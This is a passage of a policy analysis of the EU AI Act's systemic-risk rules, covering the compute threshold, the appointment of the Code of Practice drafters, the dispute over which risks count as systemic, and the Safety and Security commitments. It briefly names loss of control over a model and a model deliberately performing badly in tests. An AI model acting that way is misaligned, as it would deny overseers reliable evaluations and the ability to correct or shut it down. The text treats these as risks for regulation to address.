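The EU's method also leaves out computation after deployment. A model can often solve harder problems if it spends longer on each one, or if a company connects it to search engines and other software, but neither raises its training compute. The Commission can take autonomy and access to tools into account, but only when deciding whether to designate a particular model.

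Companies might also try to stay below the threshold. Because the Act counts compute cumulatively, a developer can't do this by dividing training into several smaller runs, but it can still stop training early. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn warn that it might then release a poorly trained model with more errors and biases. This seems plausible for a smaller company close to the threshold, but a developer competing to build the best model would lose too much by stopping while its rivals continued training.

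These objections are good reasons to combine compute with other measures, as Bas had proposed, but test results have problems too. Developers get them only after at least part of training is complete, and the law would still need to specify which results indicate that a model is dangerous.

### Pressure to revise the threshold

Article 51 of the Act requires the Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks and indicators when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Recital 111 cites better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, and states that the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society. But the Act sets no deadline, and the Commission decides when a change is necessary.

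In 2025 comments reported by Pinsent Masons, the European Commission acknowledged that the threshold was under strain, because large numbers of models were probably above it and DeepSeek had reached the frontier with less compute. Raising the threshold would address the growing number of models above it but miss even more of the efficient ones, and lowering it would have the opposite effect. The Commission also had its in-house research service, the Joint Research Centre, working on how to classify models.

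The submission in the German lobby register asked for a higher threshold and called the existing one too blunt. According to Bertuzzi, by April 2026 experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The consolidated Act of 27 July 2026, which includes the Digital Omnibus amendments, still sets it at 10^25. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules, including by fining providers.

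The case for raising the threshold is strongest on a literal reading of the Act, which defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Those models keep improving, so a model that barely passes 10^25 may have been near the frontier in 2023 and far behind it by 2026. If dozens of such models carried extra duties, the AI Office could spend its time overseeing them and learn little about the newest risks.

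The Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models, but a model does not become less dangerous because a better one exists. If it could help someone make a weapon in 2024, it could still do so two years later, and more people would probably have access to it. Raising the threshold would therefore be safer if the Commission first showed that particular older models posed little risk, rather than inferring this from their age.

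American laws offer possible refinements. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs and adds requirements for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same threshold but, except in its rule on distilled models, also requires that the compute cost more than $100 million. Llama 3.1 would fall below the compute threshold in both states. A US Treasury rule that took effect in January 2025 uses a lower figure, prohibiting certain American investments in Chinese AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs.

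The EU could raise its threshold to 10^26 and designate capable models below it individually. This would concentrate the automatic duties on the newest and largest models, but the Commission would have to find the other capable models itself, assess each one and defend its decision against the provider. Under the present threshold, the provider has to come forward and explain why its model does not belong in the tier. Raising the threshold would therefore not be worthwhile unless the AI Office and the scientific panel were prepared to use their powers much more actively.

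## The appointment of risk researchers to draft the Code of Practice

The Act's duties for the systemic-risk tier are so broad that whoever wrote the Code of Practice would decide much of what those duties required. Like the Spanish draft of November 2023, Article 56 let providers take part and other groups support the work, but it did not assign anyone to write the text. It left the arrangements to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models.

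### From a closed process to an open call

At the start of July 2024, the AI Office planned to have external consultants manage the drafting, according to Bertuzzi's *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models* (2024). Several members of Parliament, including Brando Benifei, wrote to the Commission because they believed the drafting would involve only providers at first. ANSA's *AI office must open to society, academia, businesses* (2024) reports that they feared the dominant companies would then define the rules on their own terms.

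Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that anyone interested could apply through an open call, according to Bertuzzi's *EU's AI Office to make open call for help* (2024). The AI Office published the call on 30 July, two days before the Act entered into force. ANSA (2024) called the wider consultation a turning point.

The members' letter probably helped to open the process, but it is also the main evidence that the Commission had planned to keep it closed. News of the letter and Breton's reply appeared on the same day, so the office may already have been preparing the call.

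The members of Parliament had asked for a range of voices, which a committee of companies and campaigners could have provided without putting researchers in charge. The idea of independent chairs seems to have come from the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. Zenner and Kutterer write in *Pivotal moment for EU AI regulation* that many auditors thought the companies had done too little under the first version of that code, from 2018. The Commission then brought in civil society and pushed the participants to accept an independent academic as chair. They say the AI Office used this experience as its blueprint.

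Zenner had worked on the AI Act negotiations for Axel Voss. He and Kutterer also credit Breton with suggesting codes for general-purpose AI, modelled on the 2022 disinformation code. This helps explain how the Commission could propose codes one day after France, Germany and Italy had asked for them. The three governments created the need for a compromise, and Breton already had a suitable instrument. Frontier-risk experts therefore gained their role in the drafting through a method the Commission had borrowed from its regulation of online platforms. Zenner and Kutterer do not suggest that the experts had asked for it.

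### How the AI Office chose the drafters

Academics and other independent experts could volunteer to be chairs using the same form as other participants. According to the European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), the office would select chairs for their expertise, ability to do the job and independence. The Commission also considered gender balance and the range of countries the candidates came from. The work was unpaid and would take up part of every week from September to April.

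The rules on who could take part suited frontier-risk researchers. Civil-society organisations needed a presence in the EU and had to represent a wider group that the code would affect. Companies needed existing or planned operations there. Academics and independent experts had to show relevant expertise but could live anywhere, and many leading AI safety researchers worked outside the EU.

Chairs could have no financial or other interest that might affect their impartiality, and candidates had to declare any direct or indirect interests. The AI Office could publish the declarations of those it appointed. When the European Commission (2024) announced the thirteen chairs and vice-chairs on 30 September, it included their biographies but not their declarations.

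| Working group | Drafter | Affiliation in the announcement | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, co-chair | ELLIS Alicante Foundation | Human-centred AI |
| | Alexander Peukert, co-chair | Goethe University Frankfurt | Copyright law |
| | Rishi Bommasani, vice-chair | Stanford University | Effects of general-purpose models on society |
| | Céline Castets-Renard, vice-chair | University of Ottawa | Law of digital technologies |
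| 2. Risk identification and assessment | Matthias Samwald, chair | Medical University of Vienna | Safe and reliable AI for science and medicine |
| | Marta Ziosi, vice-chair | Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Standards for frontier AI |
| | Alexander Zacherl, vice-chair | Independent | Design and evaluation of AI systems |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio, chair | Université de Montréal and Mila | Deep learning |
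| | Daniel Privitera, vice-chair | KIRA Center, Berlin | AI policy |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar, vice-chair | University of Cambridge | AI research and policy |
| 4. Internal risk management and governance | Marietje Schaake, chair | Stanford University | Technology policy |
| | Markus Anderljung, vice-chair | Center for a New American Security | AI regulation and compute governance |
| | Anka Reuel, vice-chair | Stanford University | Technical AI governance |

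Five of the thirteen clearly came from frontier-risk research or closely related government work. Besides Bengio, they included Privitera, the lead writer of the international safety report that Bengio chairs, and Anderljung, whose July 2023 paper had discussed compute thresholds. Rajkumar had co-founded the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, while advising a British minister. Zacherl had helped build the institute's research team and had earlier worked at DeepMind.

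Samwald, Ziosi and Reuel are harder to classify. Samwald's biography emphasizes science and medicine as much as safety. Ziosi studied standards for the most advanced models, but her earlier work was on algorithmic bias, a central concern of rights groups. Reuel works in technical AI governance, the study of methods for checking and enforcing rules on AI, whatever harms the rules address.

The other five came mainly from law, transparency research and digital policy. Peukert and Castets-Renard are law professors, and Castets-Renard also studies how technology affects human rights and equality. Bommasani and Oliver worked on transparency, although Oliver also sat on the advisory panel for Bengio's report. Schaake had spent ten years in the European Parliament, where she worked on trade, foreign affairs and technology.

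Nine people drafted the rules for the systemic-risk tier, in groups 2 to 4. They included all five frontier-risk researchers, Bengio among them, and the three drafters who are harder to classify. Only Schaake had a clearly different background. Frontier-risk researchers therefore made up most of the team drafting the rules they had campaigned for, but had no formal role in drafting the copyright rules.

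At least five drafters had publicly supported special treatment for the most capable or influential models. Bengio and Privitera had done so during the November 2023 dispute, Bommasani and Schaake in Stanford's compromise proposal, and Anderljung in his paper. The AI Office evidently did not consider having a known opinion on the rules a conflict of interest. That was reasonable, since most people who knew enough to draft such rules had probably already expressed a view on them. But it means that "independent" drafters had to be independent of the companies, and could still have a position on whether the companies needed strict rules.

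The chairs temporarily held the kind of official position that Haas linked to lasting influence. It gave them far more than the access the Future of Life Institute had in 2022.

### Three drafts and a final text

The AI Office had also opened a public consultation on 30 July, covering transparency and copyright, the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, and later reviews of the code. It closed on 18 September with 427 responses. Nearly 1,000 people attended the online kick-off meeting on 30 September.

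Participants could join any of the four working groups. Group 1 covered the duties of all providers, and the other three covered the extra duties of providers in the systemic-risk tier. Group 2 worked on finding and measuring risks, including how to evaluate models. Group 3 worked on reducing risks and on cybersecurity, and group 4 on how a company should manage risk internally and report serious incidents.

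The chairs based the first draft on the consultation responses and a workshop with providers. The workshop took place on 23 October (European Commission, *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers*, 2024), three weeks before the draft appeared.

Each later round followed roughly the same pattern. After the second draft, for example, participants sent written comments and the working groups met in the week of 13 January. The following week, the chairs met providers and a subgroup of the AI Board, which represents the member states. They held a summary meeting for all participants on 27 January, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

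| Date | Text | Form | Time since the previous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | One document of 36 pages | – |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | One document of 66 pages, with commitments, measures and performance indicators | 5 weeks |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Four documents with 18 commitments, 16 of them only for the systemic-risk tier | 12 weeks |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | Three chapters, each with its own authors | 17 weeks |

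The final text appeared about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, but three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August.

The AI Office initially put transparency and copyright in one group, although they serve different purposes, and divided the systemic-risk duties among three others. By the third draft, transparency and copyright had separate sections, and a single Safety and Security section combined the work of groups 2, 3 and 4.

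The office had planned for one chair to coordinate the whole text but never appointed one, and the sections came to differ in style. The lawyers wrote the copyright rules in dense legal language, while the 61 pages on safety and security included diagrams and a glossary. Because the code was divided into chapters, the Commission could later let a company sign one without the others.

### Who could change the text

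The chairs of the AI code had unusual freedom. They had to consider everyone's comments but did not need anyone's agreement to a particular rule. European standards bodies, by contrast, have to seek consensus among their members, and the companies concerned usually control the drafting of EU codes on data protection and online platforms. The chairs kept some provisions that many participants opposed, and the Commission did not welcome everything they wrote.

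The Act mentions independent experts only among those who may support the drafting of the Code. But according to MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*, the chairs and vice-chairs wrote the entire first draft, with the AI Office's support.

The AI Office also shaped the text by writing the consultation questions, choosing the chairs, setting the timetable and giving legal advice. In a note it added to the second draft, the office pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk and suggested that some of the drafters' material on the subject might fit better in its own guidelines. Readers could see from this that the office and the drafters did not fully agree on what the code should cover.

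Article 56 lists the summary of training data among the matters for the code, but officials at the office, rather than the outside experts who drafted the code, wrote the template for the summary. They let participants comment on it. Every provider must use the template, whether or not it signs the voluntary code.

Providers had their own workshops with the chairs, and only they could sign the code, though they could not vote on its text. Their objections mattered more than those of other participants because a code that no major company signed would have been of little use. They also knew the most about how their models worked and which tests were feasible, which was a practical reason to consult them closely.

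Member states had much less influence, even though three of them had prompted the idea of codes. The AI Board's group on general-purpose models formed only at the end of 2024, after the first draft had appeared, and no national authority was operating in time to contribute. The European Parliament has no role under Article 56, but its members discussed the text with the drafters in every round, so those who had negotiated the Act could object if the code departed from it.

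Before providers could rely on the code, the AI Office and the AI Board had to judge it adequate. They published their assessments on 1 August 2025, three weeks after the final text. Such quick approval suggests that the chairs had already adjusted the text to what officials and the main companies would accept. The chairs could write stricter rules than the companies wanted, but not so strict that the code became useless.

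It is hard to say which of them secured a particular provision, because all the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to reveal details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written permission. The drafts show what changed from one version to the next, but not who persuaded whom. The counterfactual test is therefore about as difficult to apply to the code as to the trilogues.

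### Objections to the process

Three influential members of Parliament questioned the timing of the appointments and the chairs' international expertise, according to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*. The Commission could answer that it had recruited widely. Ten of the thirteen appointees came from EU countries, but eight worked for institutions in Britain, Canada or the United States.

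The drafters also had many connections with one another. In group 3, Privitera was the lead writer of Bengio's report and Rajkumar had done research at Mila, the institute Bengio founded. Bommasani, Schaake and Reuel were all at Stanford. None of the thirteen represented a consumer organisation, a trade union or a small business. The AI Office had reserved the role for academics and independent experts, which kept out company lobbyists but also representatives of affected groups.

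This narrow selection is easier to defend for the parts of the code on testing models for dangerous abilities and protecting them against theft, because few people know how to do either and those who do tend to know each other. But technical expertise does not settle which harms to society a company should have to consider, and this question became one of the main disputes over the code.

Some lawyers objected to the drafting method. A critique published in April (Verfassungsblog, 2025) accepted that the chairs were competent and willing to consider different views, but argued that no legal rules of procedure governed their work and that the code had therefore become a hurried, top-down attempt to regulate. It also argued that the draft created duties missing from the Act, such as having external evaluators examine a model before its release.

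The first complaint is largely justified, because the AI Office designed most of the procedure itself, but the Act had given it only nine months, and international standards bodies were still early in their own work on these models. The second complaint is weaker, because a code meant to add detail to broad duties will inevitably contain things the Act does not mention, and a provider that rejects them can show compliance in another way.

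Small organisations found the pace particularly difficult. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, draws on interviews with participants, some of them anonymous. Participants in the online meetings could not unmute themselves or type comments. They submitted questions beforehand and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before they had seen the document under discussion.

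Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for a full list of the individual participants but never received one. She wrote down the names she saw on her screen and looked them up to find possible allies. Her organisation complained to the Commission about a "rushed procedure". Many civil-society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process, and Reporters Without Borders eventually left it. The 66-page second draft reached participants six days before Christmas, and the working groups met to discuss it in mid-January.

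The Commission denied that technology companies had better access than others. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise. In his reading, the AI Office included civil society, which the Act did not require, and gave providers direct access to the chairs. Other groups could also ask the chairs for separate meetings.

Nearly 1,000 people could not realistically have held a detailed discussion in the time available. This excuses the crowded meetings, but not the failure to circulate documents. For instance, the AI Office had promised all participants the minutes of the provider workshops, but Corporate Europe Observatory's sources did not receive them.

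The process became less open after the third draft. Participants sent their last written comments at the end of March, and the chairs then worked for more than three months without publishing another version. Some exchanges continued, including the first workshop specifically for civil society. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human-rights organisation, recalled hearing there that only minor changes were still possible.

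In June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) objected in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the work neared its end. Publishing the earlier drafts had let outsiders spot a weakened rule and object before it became final. They lost that chance for the last revision, though the chairs may have needed some privacy to settle a text that companies would sign.

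### The complaint about the consultancies

The consultants stayed involved after the AI Office opened up the process. The Commission gave the contract to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank. In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. According to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, they argued that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because both had a commercial interest in the rules.

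Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot, and received a Microsoft partner award in 2024 while it was supporting the AI Office. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which earned substantial revenue from generative AI services and called itself a key partner of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The Centre for European Policy Studies counted all the large technology companies among its corporate members, who paid €15,000 to €30,000 a year.

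These ties do not prove a breach of the rules. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the two groups consulted, said that the Commission has wide discretion in hiring consultants and that business ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. But he thought these ties could compromise the consultants and might be a problem from a democratic point of view. The Commission had reason to be careful, because the Ombudsman had warned in a 2020 case about giving policy contracts to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

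Any effect the consultants had on the text was probably small. People who dealt with them said the consultants organised meetings, handled communications and collected questions, while the chairs did the drafting. But the consultants also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. A biased summary could have kept an objection from reaching the chairs, although neither group gave an example of this.

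The European Ombudsman does not appear to have published a decision on the complaint by December 2026. Its *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) marks the end of a separate inquiry, into the energy consumption of general-purpose models.

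## The dispute over which risks count as systemic

The Act requires providers in the systemic-risk tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks, but its articles do not list them. Recital 110, in the explanatory preamble, gives examples that range from biological weapons and cyberattacks to discrimination and disinformation. The Act left it to the Code of Practice to identify the types of risk more precisely, so the drafters' list would determine which harms providers that signed the code had to investigate. The list became one of the most disputed parts of the code.

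### Four versions of the list

In November 2024, the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six systemic risks:

- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- the use of models to automate AI research
- persuasion and manipulation
- large-scale discrimination.

Signatories "may identify further systemic risks", such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance. The drafters also asked participants which risks to add and how to treat AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

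The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed five "selected systemic risks", down from six in the first draft, because the drafters had made automated AI research part of "loss of human oversight". Large-scale illegal discrimination was still on the list. A lower tier of "additional risks for consideration" included privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material and harm to infrastructure. The first draft had already separated its six named risks from all others, so the new label did not demote the additional risks. The second draft was stricter in one respect, because it required signatories to consider them.

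The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) made a bigger change in March 2025. It removed discrimination from the mandatory group, which left four "selected types of systemic risk", and moved it to a list of "other types of risks for potential consideration", alongside privacy, freedom of expression, democratic processes and many others. Signatories still had to select a risk from this second list, but only if they themselves judged it to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

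The final text of July 2025, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, has two routes for identifying risks. On the first, a signatory lists the risks that could stem from its model, based on five types in Appendix 1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then analyses the nature and sources of each one and decides which are systemic. On the second, it must include four "specified systemic risks", whatever the first route produces:

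- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm, for example if a model makes it much easier to develop or use such weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, in which someone uses a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

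| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
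| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | For "potential consideration" | An example the provider must draw on when listing possible risks |
| Privacy | An example of a further risk | An "additional" risk | For "potential consideration" | As for discrimination |
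| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Open question | An "additional" risk | For "potential consideration" | As for discrimination |

The four risks in the final mandatory list were mandatory in every draft, so the dispute was mostly about what else belonged with them.

### Why the drafters wanted a short list

The drafters relied mainly on the Act's condition that a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. The nine drafters called this the "core component" of the Act's definition of systemic risk in a statement published with the final text and reproduced on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. The risk that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would easily meet this condition, because weaker models cannot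 do so. Gender stereotypes fit it less well, since they also appear in small and old models.

They also argued that other rules already covered much of what they had left out. In a note to the third draft, they called the omitted risks serious but "better addressed" elsewhere. They mentioned the Act's own rules on AI systems, EU data protection law, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. An employer's recruitment software, for example, already counts as high-risk under the Act. The employer also knows whom it rejects, while the developer of the underlying model usually does not.

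A short list is also easier to turn into tests. For the second draft, the drafters asked whether methods for assessing each risk existed or could reasonably be developed, and whether a model's developer could apply them. The third draft required signatories to define measurable levels for the selected risks, including one they would consider unacceptable. Such levels are hard to set for risks to freedom of expression. A company may also investigate a few well-defined dangers more thoroughly than it would a long list.

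Some of these arguments do not explain why the drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list. Researchers had measured bias in language models for years, and the Future of Life Institute had cited such work on GPT-3 in 2022. Tests for loss of control were newer and less settled. Discrimination had also met the drafters' own criteria in December. By March, they were applying the condition about capabilities more strictly. They said they had "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to those capabilities.

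Supporters of the change also wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used, according to CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter from critics of the third draft. This was a reasonable aim for a voluntary code, but it could not determine what the law required.

The mandatory list suited frontier-risk experts, who made up most of the team that wrote it. They did not have to invent its contents, because recital 110 already mentions weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. Their influence is easier to see in which risks stayed mandatory. The recital also mentions bias and discrimination, but by March only the risks closer to the experts' own concerns were still on the list.

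### Why rights groups objected

A week after the third draft, the European office of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, published the fullest legal criticism, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes harm to fundamental rights. It objected to a two-step test in which a model first had to qualify for the systemic-risk tier, and each risk then had to result from the capabilities that set the most advanced models apart.

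CDT also found an inconsistency in the third draft. Serious incidents include breaches of fundamental-rights law, so a company following the draft could be required to report a kind of harm that it did not have to look for.

The group went through the other laws in turn and found gaps in each:

- **The Act's rules on AI systems.** A product built on a model in the systemic-risk tier may not itself be high-risk. Even if it is, its maker has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information.
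- **Data protection law.** Regulators decide case by case whether the law covers a model that developers trained on personal data, and developers choose many of the safeguards themselves.
- **The Digital Services Act.** Its duty to assess risks applies only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act.** It applies to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

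The first gap matters most because a company that builds recruitment software can test it for bias but cannot retrain someone else's model, as the AI Now Institute argued in 2023.

CDT also argued on the drafters' terms, citing research on African American English in which larger models processed the dialect better but were more biased against its speakers. If bias can grow with scale, some discrimination may be specific to advanced models. This is a good reason to investigate whether it does in each new model, though one line of research cannot show that every risk to fundamental rights grows with scale.

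Concern about child protection added to the pressure. Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025), in *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, noted that the training data of some popular models contains child sexual abuse material. Few outsiders can inspect such data, so the developer is often the only one in the supply chain able to find and remove the material. That makes child protection a better argument for duties on developers than most of the arguments about discrimination.

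Caroli had helped write the Act as an adviser to Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators. She and her co-authors explained that the negotiators took recital 110 almost entirely from the G7's code of conduct for advanced AI, which asks developers to address bias, privacy and disinformation. In 2023, France, Germany and Italy had wanted to build on that code. This history made it hard for the drafters to argue that international practice supported leaving these subjects out.

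The joint letter made a similar point using Bengio's International AI Safety Report. The 2025 edition describes biased output, privacy violations and abusive images as "already well established" harms of general-purpose AI. Critics could therefore quote the report against a draft Bengio had helped to write, which was awkward for him. But the passage also gives the drafters some support, because a harm that is already well established is not obviously specific to the newest models.

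The letter's signatories found that only one of the company safety frameworks the drafters had cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material. A code modelled on these frameworks would repeat their omissions. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, Article 19 and the children's rights group 5Rights Foundation. The Future Society and Pour Demain also signed. The Future Society had long worked for strict rules on the most capable models, but supporting those rules did not require it to accept the drafters' reading of systemic risk.

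Some companies disliked the list as well. Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models, first raised concerns about the selected risks in November and repeated them in its comments on the third draft. It wanted a code that let companies focus on more immediate problems.

### The negotiators' letter

The most authoritative objection came on 25 March, when eight people who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. The signatories came from four political groups in Parliament and from the Spanish presidency. They included Benifei, Axel Voss and Carme Artigas, who had represented the presidency in the trilogues. Dragoș Tudorache, Parliament's other lead negotiator, did not sign.

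They complained that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was now "entirely voluntary" and wrote that "this was never the intention of the trilogue agreement".

1. A model can enter the systemic-risk tier through its training compute or because the Commission designates it, partly for its size and reach.
2. Once the model is in the tier, its provider must assess any systemic risks it may pose, including risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole.
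3. The drafters had confused these two stages. They had taken the test for classifying a model and used it to decide which risks the provider must examine.
4. A code cannot narrow a law in this way. Under the EU court's case-law, the legislature must settle the essential rules itself.

The signatories compared the Act to the Digital Services Act, under which a large platform cannot ignore a risk just because smaller platforms also pose it. They asked Virkkunen to reject any code that did not respect the Act's principles.

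The signatories were right that classification and assessment are separate steps, since the Act puts them in different articles. But the third step of their argument has a serious weakness, because the phrase "specific to the high-impact capabilities" is part of the definition of systemic risk itself. The drafters did not simply borrow it from the classification rules. The letter quotes the types of harm in the definition but does not address this phrase. The comparison with the Digital Services Act has the same problem unless that law also limits the risks it covers to those specific to large platforms, which the signatories did not suggest.

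The letter is more persuasive about models that the Commission designates because of their reach. Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to DeepSeek, R1 used too little compute to reach the threshold, but the AI Office could still designate it because many people used it. If DeepSeek then signed the code, it could decide that bias and disinformation were not specific to advanced capabilities and leave them out. It could therefore disregard much of the harm that wide use might cause, even though wide use was the reason for the designation.

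The drafting history also supports the negotiators' position. They added fundamental rights to the definition in the last days of the 2023 talks, so an interpretation that made those words almost irrelevant would be hard to defend. But a court would give more weight to the adopted text than to what some negotiators later said they had intended.

Their fourth step is correct as a principle but applies awkwardly to a voluntary document. The code could not cancel a duty in the Act, and the third draft said that gaps in the code did not release providers from their responsibilities. But signatories would use the code to show that they complied with the Act, so an omission could go unchallenged for years even if it had no legal effect.

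"Entirely voluntary" was also an exaggeration, because signatories had to select other risks that met the conditions. But the critics were right to worry that a company could decide a risk did not qualify without first investigating it in any structured way.

The best reading of the definition probably lies between the two positions. Discrimination can count as a systemic risk if a model's advanced capabilities cause the harm or make it substantially worse, but not merely because the model is very capable. Nobody can determine for all models in advance whether their capabilities have this effect, so the provider has to investigate.

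### What the final text conceded

The final text moved a long way towards such an investigation. Every signatory must now start from types of risk that include risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. Signatories must also draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, democratic processes and child sexual abuse material, along with a few new entries such as public mental health and the concentration of power.

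The drafters also changed the supporting lists to make capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" a possible source of systemic risk. Signatories must also consider whether a risk increases with a model's reach, which partly addresses the argument about widely used models.

But the drafters kept their main condition, that a systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities. It is the first of three "essential characteristics" that Appendix 1 takes from the Act's definition.

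A provider that finds its new model favours male names when ranking job applications has to put discrimination on its initial list of risks and examine the evidence. If smaller models show the same bias, it could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and do nothing more about it under the code. It has to report its process to the AI Office, which could question that conclusion. But the provider has to analyse all four specified risks, even if it thinks, for example, that its model could not help anyone make a weapon.

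If the frontier-risk experts' interpretation of the condition were applied strictly, help with cyberattacks could stop counting as a systemic risk once older models could provide it. By naming cyber offence in the code, the drafters also prevented signatories from using this argument.

The critics therefore won more on procedure than on substance. They had asked the Commission in their joint letter to include fundamental rights and child protection in the list of types of systemic risk, and the final text does this almost literally. They had also objected that the third draft replaced an investigation with a choice, and the final text restored the investigation. But discrimination did not return to the mandatory list, and CDT did not get the broader definition it wanted, based on the scale of a model's impact as well as on new capabilities.

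It is unclear whether the groups thought this was enough. The Ada Lovelace Institute signed the March letter but does not appear to have published its view of the final list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), written in August, says that signatories must identify systemic risks on the basis of the five types of risk. This duty is closer to what the critics had asked for than to the third draft, but the analysis only describes it and does not show that companies will take it seriously.

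The March protests most likely caused the change. The final text met several of the critics' demands, and the negotiators had sent their letter to the commissioner whose staff would have to judge whether the code was adequate. The drafters had not changed their minds about the law. In their July statement, they asked the Commission to announce that it would apply the systemic-risk duties only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". Such an announcement would make it easier for providers to dismiss discrimination and privacy risks after examining them.

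## What the Safety and Security chapter requires of companies

The list of risks determines what a company must investigate. The rest of the Safety and Security chapter sets out, in ten commitments, what signatories with models in the systemic-risk tier must do about those risks. Samwald and colleagues mostly set goals rather than prescribe particular tests or safeguards. They often require "state-of-the-art" methods, which they define as going beyond what providers already accept as best practice, so the standard should rise as research improves.

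Following the chapter isn't conclusive evidence that a company complies with the Act, so the AI Office can still object. Smaller companies can comply in simpler ways, such as writing less detailed reports.

### The ten commitments

Under Commitment 1, a company writes a Safety and Security Framework, its general policy for managing systemic risks. In it, the company explains when it will test its models, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will need at each level of risk and who is responsible. It must also estimate when it will have a model more dangerous than any it has built so far. The company reviews the framework at least once a year after releasing a model and records the reasons for any change. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.

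Commitment 2 requires every signatory to examine four specified risks and to identify any others. For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could come about.

Commitment 3 requires companies to analyze each risk. A company gathers evidence from sources such as incident databases and expert interviews, tests the model, and develops scenarios that trace the steps by which the model could cause harm. It then estimates how likely and severe the harm would be, in words or numbers. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in those scenarios would. They must also guard against the model deliberately performing badly.

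Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. The company can do without them if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, such as a smaller version of that earlier model. It can also do without them if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give some outside researchers free access to the model for further tests. It cannot retaliate against researchers who follow its disclosure rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

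The chapter's central decision, set out in Commitment 4, is whether a model's risks are acceptable. In its framework, the company defines levels of risk, called risk tiers, mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The company also applies a safety margin, treating a limit as reached somewhat early to allow for abilities that the tests missed, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and if necessary restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.

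Commitments 5 and 6 deal with safeguards. Commitment 5 covers the model's behaviour. A company might train the model to refuse certain requests, monitor its use or limit access to vetted customers. The company can choose its methods, but they must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them.

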